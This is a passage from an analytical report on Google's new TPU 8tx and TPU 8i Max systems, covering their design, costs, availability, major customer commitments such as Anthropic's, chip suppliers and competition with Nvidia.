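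Google's rivals are also trying to make PyTorch less dependent on Nvidia. Wheatley reports that Amazon announced TorchNeuron, similar software for its Trainium chips, in the same week as TorchTPU's release. Amazon also contributed code to PyTorch that separates several features from Nvidia's hardware. These efforts could weaken CUDA's advantage, but they would help every competing chip, not just the TPU.

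### Different design goals

Chirag Dekate, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget in April that Google and Nvidia were "operating in two different trade-off spaces". In Dekate's view, Nvidia has to design hardware that many cloud companies can install and use for many kinds of work. Google can specialise more, because Google and customers who know TPUs well will run most of its chips.

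The InferenceX work supports this view. Ironwood produced cheap tokens after Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning the software for one model, while GPUs handle a wider range of model designs without losing much speed. But the test does not support Dekate's other claim, that specialised chips "will always" outperform general-purpose ones, because Ironwood was slower than Nvidia's GPUs at most settings and its advantage came mainly from its lower cost.

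Dekate was speaking about TPU 8t and TPU 8i, before Google announced the new systems. TPU 8tx is for banks and governments that may have no experience with TPUs, and some of them will install it in their own buildings. These customers will need the broad software support that Dekate associates with Nvidia.

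## Why is Google adding versions, and who will get them?

Google says its customers benefit more from several specialised systems than from one chip for everyone. Reusing finished chips makes this practical, because each extra version takes months to develop instead of years. Bloomberg reports that both new systems will launch in 2027. Google has not published prices. New customers may have to wait longer, because existing ones have already reserved every TPU Google has.

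### The case for several versions

According to Slashdot, Vahdat told Bloomberg that Google could build "a single chip that tries to address the whole market", but that specialised versions deliver much more value. Google adapted its chips for tasks customers had requested. Vahdat's examples for TPU 8i Max were drug discovery, mathematics and coding.

The technical argument for separate versions is that customers otherwise pay for hardware their work barely uses. During decode, for example, a training chip's extra arithmetic units are mostly idle. Networks involve a similar trade-off. In ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026), Vahdat says Google's default way of connecting chips "didn't support latency, it supported throughput, it supported bandwidth". A single network designed to do everything well would need more links, and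 training customers would pay for short routes they rarely need.

### From years to months

A new chip takes years to develop because most of the steps have to happen in order. Engineers decide what the chip should do, design its logic, test the logic in simulation and produce a layout that sets the position of every circuit and wire. The manufacturer then takes months to make the first samples. If the samples have a serious flaw, engineers have to correct the layout and wait for new ones.

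Google had already done this work for TPU 8t and TPU 8i. TPU 8i Max still needs a new package, with matching boards, power supplies and cooling. TPU 8tx needs a different host, a Boardfly network and security firmware. Google says this approach can deliver specialised systems "in a matter of months rather than years", Tom's Hardware reports.

The dates are consistent with that claim but don't prove it. Google announced the new systems less than seven months after it introduced the chips, but it hasn't said when it started work on the systems. Customers can't get them until 2027. The saving applies only to the later versions, since Google first had to spend years developing the two chips.

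*Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* (Peddie, 2026) describes a change from one processor every two years to two in one year, and reports that Vahdat expects the pace to increase. But Google was already introducing TPUs more often than once every two years, with TPU v5p in 2023, Ironwood in 2025, and Trillium in between. Google Cloud calls 2026 the first year with four new TPU systems, but those systems contain only two new chips.

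Google also uses AI to speed up chip design. Google says its AlphaChip system and Gemini models have cut some layout work from weeks to hours, according to *谷歌加速挑战英伟达* ("Google speeds up its challenge to Nvidia"), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (刘, 2026). AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning. It places a chip's large blocks one at a time, then receives a score based on features such as the total length of the wires between them. Shorter wires save energy and let signals arrive sooner. Over many attempts, AlphaChip learns which placements score well.

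Faster layout helps most when engineers have to repeat it, which they often do as the logic changes. Ten rounds take 30 weeks at three weeks each, but 30 hours at three hours each. AI layout doesn't shorten the months that the factory needs to make samples. It also can't explain much of how quickly Google developed the two new systems, because the layouts of their TPU chips already existed.

### What variety costs

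Google has not said what the extra versions cost. Part of the cost is one-off work, such as engineering and testing, which Google has to recover from the units it makes, so a smaller production run means a higher cost per unit.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new chip costs $500 million to develop and a new system built from existing chips costs $50 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that an Ironwood chip costs $1.21 an hour, or about $42,000 over four years. If a specialised version does 10% more work for the same money, the improvement is worth about $4,200 per chip. Google would have to deploy about 120,000 chips to recover the cost of the new chip, but only about 12,000, or roughly ten pods of TPU 8i's size, to recover the cost of the new system.

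Reuse therefore lets Google serve a much smaller market. This matters most for TPU 8tx, because banks and ministries may need far fewer chips than a company that trains large models.

Having more versions can also leave hardware idle when demand shifts. Suppose ordinary inference needs 60 to 100 racks and long-context work needs 20 to 60, but the total is always 120. If every rack could do both jobs, 120 would be enough. With separate racks for each job, Google would need 160 to cover both peaks, and 40 would always be idle.

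The new systems are flexible enough to avoid most of this. TPU 8i Max can also run ordinary inference, and TPU 8tx can process work that needs no protection, though it will probably generate each token more slowly than TPU 8i. But a bank that requires hardware protection can't move its confidential work to spare TPU 8t machines, so Google could run short of TPU 8tx while other systems had room.

Shared silicon also lets Google order TPU 8i chips before it knows how many customers want TPU 8i Max, and wait until the manufacturer assembles them to choose between single and double packages.

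Software is a continuing expense. The four systems use different combinations of two chips, two types of host and two networks. If Google supports 20 models in two number formats, it has 40 cases to test on one system and 160 on four, not counting Ironwood and Trillium. Much of the code should carry over, since an operation tuned for TPU 8i should run on each chip in TPU 8i Max. The code that moves data between chips will need more work. For TPU 8tx, engineers have to combine TPU 8t's arithmetic code with Boardfly communication code that they first wrote for a chip with different communication hardware.

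### Release dates and prices

By mid-November 2026, seven months after Google introduced TPU 8t and TPU 8i, neither was generally available, meaning that customers could not yet order them on Google's normal terms. Google Cloud listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon" and linked to prices only for Ironwood and Trillium. Cloud companies often give selected customers early access, so some may already be using the new chips.

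Google said in April that TPU 8t and TPU 8i would be available later in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). The research firm NAND Research puts general availability in late 2027. Google's statement is better evidence of its plans, but by mid-November only about six weeks of 2026 remained. Both dates could be right if the first customers get access in 2026 and general availability follows a year later.

| System | Date from Google | Date from press or analysts | Status in mid-November 2026 |
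|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | – | – | Generally available |
| TPU 8t and TPU 8i | Later in 2026 | Late 2027 (NAND Research) | Coming soon |
| TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max | None published | 2027 (Bloomberg) | Coming soon |

A delay to the original chips would probably delay the new systems as well, because they use the same silicon.

Tom's Hardware noted on 12 November that Google had given no prices or shipping dates for TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max. Until Google publishes prices, customers can't calculate what a token will cost on either system. If TPU 8i Max costs twice as much as TPU 8i, customers will pay the same per chip, and any benefit will have to come from the package's internal link and the denser racks. The price of TPU 8tx would show how much extra Google charges for confidentiality.

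### Three ways to get a TPU

Until 2026, outside customers mainly rented TPUs through Google Cloud. Renting is still the simplest option, because Google supplies the building, power and cooling, and a customer can stop renting when demand falls.

In April, Google announced that it would also sell TPU systems to selected customers for their own data centres. It made the first deliveries in the second quarter, according to 刘. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported in July that the TPU was beginning to change from a cloud-only product into a hardware business. A buyer controls who can enter the building but has to provide power and water cooling, and pays for any chips that sit idle.

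In 2027, Oracle's cloud will become the third way to get TPUs. Kitson (2026) describes this in *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition* as the first time a large competing cloud company will offer them. A company that already keeps its data with Oracle could use TPUs without moving the data to Google. Neither Kitson nor 刘 says which TPU systems Oracle will offer.

If Oracle offers TPU 8tx, the bank in the earlier example could divide its trust among more companies. Google would still design the TPU and probably sign its firmware, but Oracle would run the hypervisor and control access to the servers. An attack that needed both a malicious TPU and a malicious operator would then require Google and Oracle, or intruders in both, to cooperate.

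#### Do the new systems belong in private data centres?

According to LeMagIT, both new systems suit private data centres better than the cloud. This fits Google's plans to let selected customers install TPU 8tx themselves. Some governments also don't allow sensitive data to leave their own buildings.

But confidential computing is most useful where someone else operates the machine. In a bank's own building, it would mainly benefit the developer of a licensed model, whose weights the bank could otherwise copy.

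There is less reason to think that TPU 8i Max belongs mainly in private data centres. Its density would help any operator that runs out of floor space before it runs out of power, and cloud companies also serve models with very long contexts. LeMagIT says both systems contain x86 cores, but Google has confirmed an x86 host only for TPU 8tx. LeMagIT's belief about the cores may have influenced its view of where the systems belong.

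### Who has committed to buy TPUs?

Vahdat says Google has nearly 100 TPU customers, including leading AI companies, trading firms, retailers and universities. It is hard to infer sales from this number because a university project and a company that rents a million chips each count as one customer.

Google Cloud reports results for some of the smaller TPU customers. The trading firm Citadel Securities runs research workloads on Ironwood two to four times as fast and at 30% lower cost, and Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, trains models twice as fast at no extra cost. These examples show that businesses outside AI research use TPUs, but they don't show how TPUs compare with current GPUs, because Google chose the examples and doesn't say what hardware the companies used before.

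The table separates agreements from looser reports.

| Company | What it has agreed or said | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to 1 million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars (October 2025) | Company announcement |
| Anthropic | Several gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity, with Google and Broadcom (April 2026) | Company announcement |
| Anthropic | Up to $150 billion of TPUs from 2028 to 2031 | Press reports of regulatory filings |
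| Oracle | TPUs in its cloud from 2027 | Company announcement |
| Meta | Use of TPUs | Press reports, without contract terms |
| Apple | Use of TPUs | Press report, without contract terms |
| OpenAI | Possible purchase of TPUs | Conflicting reports |

Anthropic has by far the largest known commitments. Based on SemiAnalysis's hourly estimate, running a million Ironwood chips would cost about $10.6 billion a year, so "tens of billions" would cover several years. At Ironwood's rate of about 1.1 kilowatts per chip, each gigawatt in the April agreement would power roughly 900,000 chips.

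#### The $150 billion agreement

Kitson's article, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, attributes the figure of up to $150 billion to regulatory filings. Other accounts of Anthropic's IPO filing give larger totals. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) puts the commitments tied to TPUs at roughly $400 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts Anthropic's TPU and GPU contracts together at $800 billion.

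These figures are consistent. Most likely, the $150 billion is the limit of one purchase agreement, and the $400 billion also includes rented TPUs and other contracts. If so, TPUs account for about half of Anthropic's total commitments. The filing is the authority on the exact terms, and "up to" means that Anthropic may buy less.

Spread evenly over four years, the $150 billion agreement could cost Anthropic $37.5 billion a year. That is about twice what Anthropic was spending on all its computing in early 2026, which Downing puts at $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, or about $18 billion annually. Anthropic can afford the agreement only if its revenue or outside funding keeps growing. Downing reports that Claude brings in enough to cover the cost of serving it, but not necessarily enough to pay for the hardware on order.

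Some of the funding could come from Google. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* reports that Google may buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing price. Google had not done so when Anthropic filed, and any purchase would reduce the amount available under a separate financing facility. When a supplier finances its customer, the customer's orders are weaker evidence of independent demand, but $10 billion is only about 7% of the $150 billion agreement.

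The agreement is also weak evidence of demand for the two new systems. Its purchases start in 2028, when Google will probably have a newer generation to sell. Anthropic's current spending also suggests that it needs TPU 8t and TPU 8i, which handle training and post-training, more than the new systems. Downing reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill, and that most of the rest went to research and development.

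#### Meta, Apple and OpenAI

Kitson names Meta and Apple as major TPU customers, and Tom's Hardware mentions Meta's recent move to TPUs. Neither gives the size or length of a contract.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI has confirmed a plan to buy TPUs. Parekh wrote on 29 October that OpenAI had said it planned to buy them. Twelve days later, 刘 attributed the plan to press reports and wrote that it had no official confirmation. OpenAI was advertising for an engineer to make its most advanced models run well on TPUs, which suggests serious interest, but a company can also hire such an engineer to evaluate a chip or to use rented ones. Even if OpenAI did announce a plan, it may not have signed an order.

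### Who makes the chips, and how many can they make?

Google designs the TPU's architecture, but other companies help turn it into a finished product. A design partner typically helps with the physical layout, arranges production and provides ready-made circuits, such as those that send data off the chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then makes the chips. NAND Research says it uses its 2-nanometre process.

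Reports differ on who Google's design partners are. Kitson says that Google currently works with Broadcom, and that Vahdat would not say whether MediaTek or Marvell would join as Google adds suppliers. NAND Research says that Broadcom designs TPU 8t and MediaTek designs TPU 8i. NAND Research's account is more specific and probably closer to the truth, since Kitson may have simplified by naming only Google's main partner. If so, TPU 8tx uses the chip developed with Broadcom, and TPU 8i Max uses two of the chips developed with MediaTek.

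Marvell already has an agreement with Google. Hart (2026), in *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon*, connects it to a warrant of 18 August 2026 for up to 58,970,907 shares at $206.58 each. A warrant gives its holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price. The $12.2 billion in the title is what all the shares would cost, not an order for chips. Marvell probably issued the warrant to Google, since suppliers sometimes reward a customer's purchases with warrants on their own shares, although Hart writes that Google issued it to Marvell.

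More design partners would not solve the whole problem if they all relied on the same factories. Kitson reports shortages of both manufacturing capacity and memory. Money does not seem to be the main constraint, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its planned 2026 capital spending to $195–205 billion, according to Peddie. *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) reports that an analyst suggested Google might use Intel's factories to meet its goals.

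The new systems don't relieve the shortage. A thousand TPU 8i chips can fill 1,000 ordinary packages or 500 TPU 8i Max packages, and probably need the same amount of memory either way. Each TPU 8t chip that Google puts into a TPU 8tx is unavailable for large training pods.

Scarcity may nevertheless be a reason to offer more versions. While Google can't make more chips, it can earn more from each one by selling it for work that customers value highly. A bank that is legally required to use confidential computing might pay more for a protected TPU than another customer would for an ordinary one. Google hasn't given this reason, but it is consistent with Vahdat's argument about value.

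Scarcity also affects who gets the systems first. Companies with existing agreements, and those that asked for the new versions, are the most likely early customers. A regulated business that has never used TPUs may have to wait, even though Google designed TPU 8tx for businesses like it.

### How much of a threat is this to Nvidia?

Most press coverage presented the announcement as a step in Google's growing rivalry with Nvidia. Reuters wrote that Google was "stepping up its challenge" to Nvidia's dominance (*Google unveils new AI chip variants as cloud demand surges*, carried by Dunya News, 2026).

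Google's sales support that view. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the September quarter, to $30.71 billion, and Alphabet said that TPU sales had contributed meaningfully. Alphabet expects TPU revenue to grow markedly in 2027, according to 刘. Reuters gives no separate figure for TPUs, and Google Cloud also sells many other services, so the doubling doesn't measure TPU sales.

Analysts' forecasts go much further. One estimate in Parekh's article puts TPU sales at $138 billion in 2028, more than Google Cloud's current annualized revenue of about $123 billion. The analyst in Shilov's report thinks Google could build more accelerators in 2028 than Nvidia sells.

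Counting accelerators can mislead, however, because one Nvidia Rubin has about 2.8 times the peak speed of a TPU 8t. Google could build twice as many chips as Nvidia and still have less computing power. The forecast also compares what Google builds with what Nvidia sells. Google has used TPUs mainly for its own products, such as Search, YouTube and Gemini, and those chips compete with Nvidia only by reducing what Google buys from Nvidia.

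Large TPU customers still buy chips from other companies. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, and that OpenAI and Meta have each committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators. Using several suppliers gives these companies more chips and more bargaining power on price. A new TPU contract therefore doesn't mean a customer is leaving Nvidia. Google itself buys Nvidia's GPUs and rents them out alongside its TPUs.

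Nvidia is specialising too. Besides CPUs and confidential computing, it offers inference hardware that uses technology from Groq, after a deal that Peake values at $20 billion.

Google and Nvidia compete less directly for now because customers want more accelerators than manufacturers can produce. Google can therefore sell every TPU it makes without taking sales from Nvidia. Shilov likewise expects greater TPU production to help Google and Intel without necessarily hurting Nvidia.
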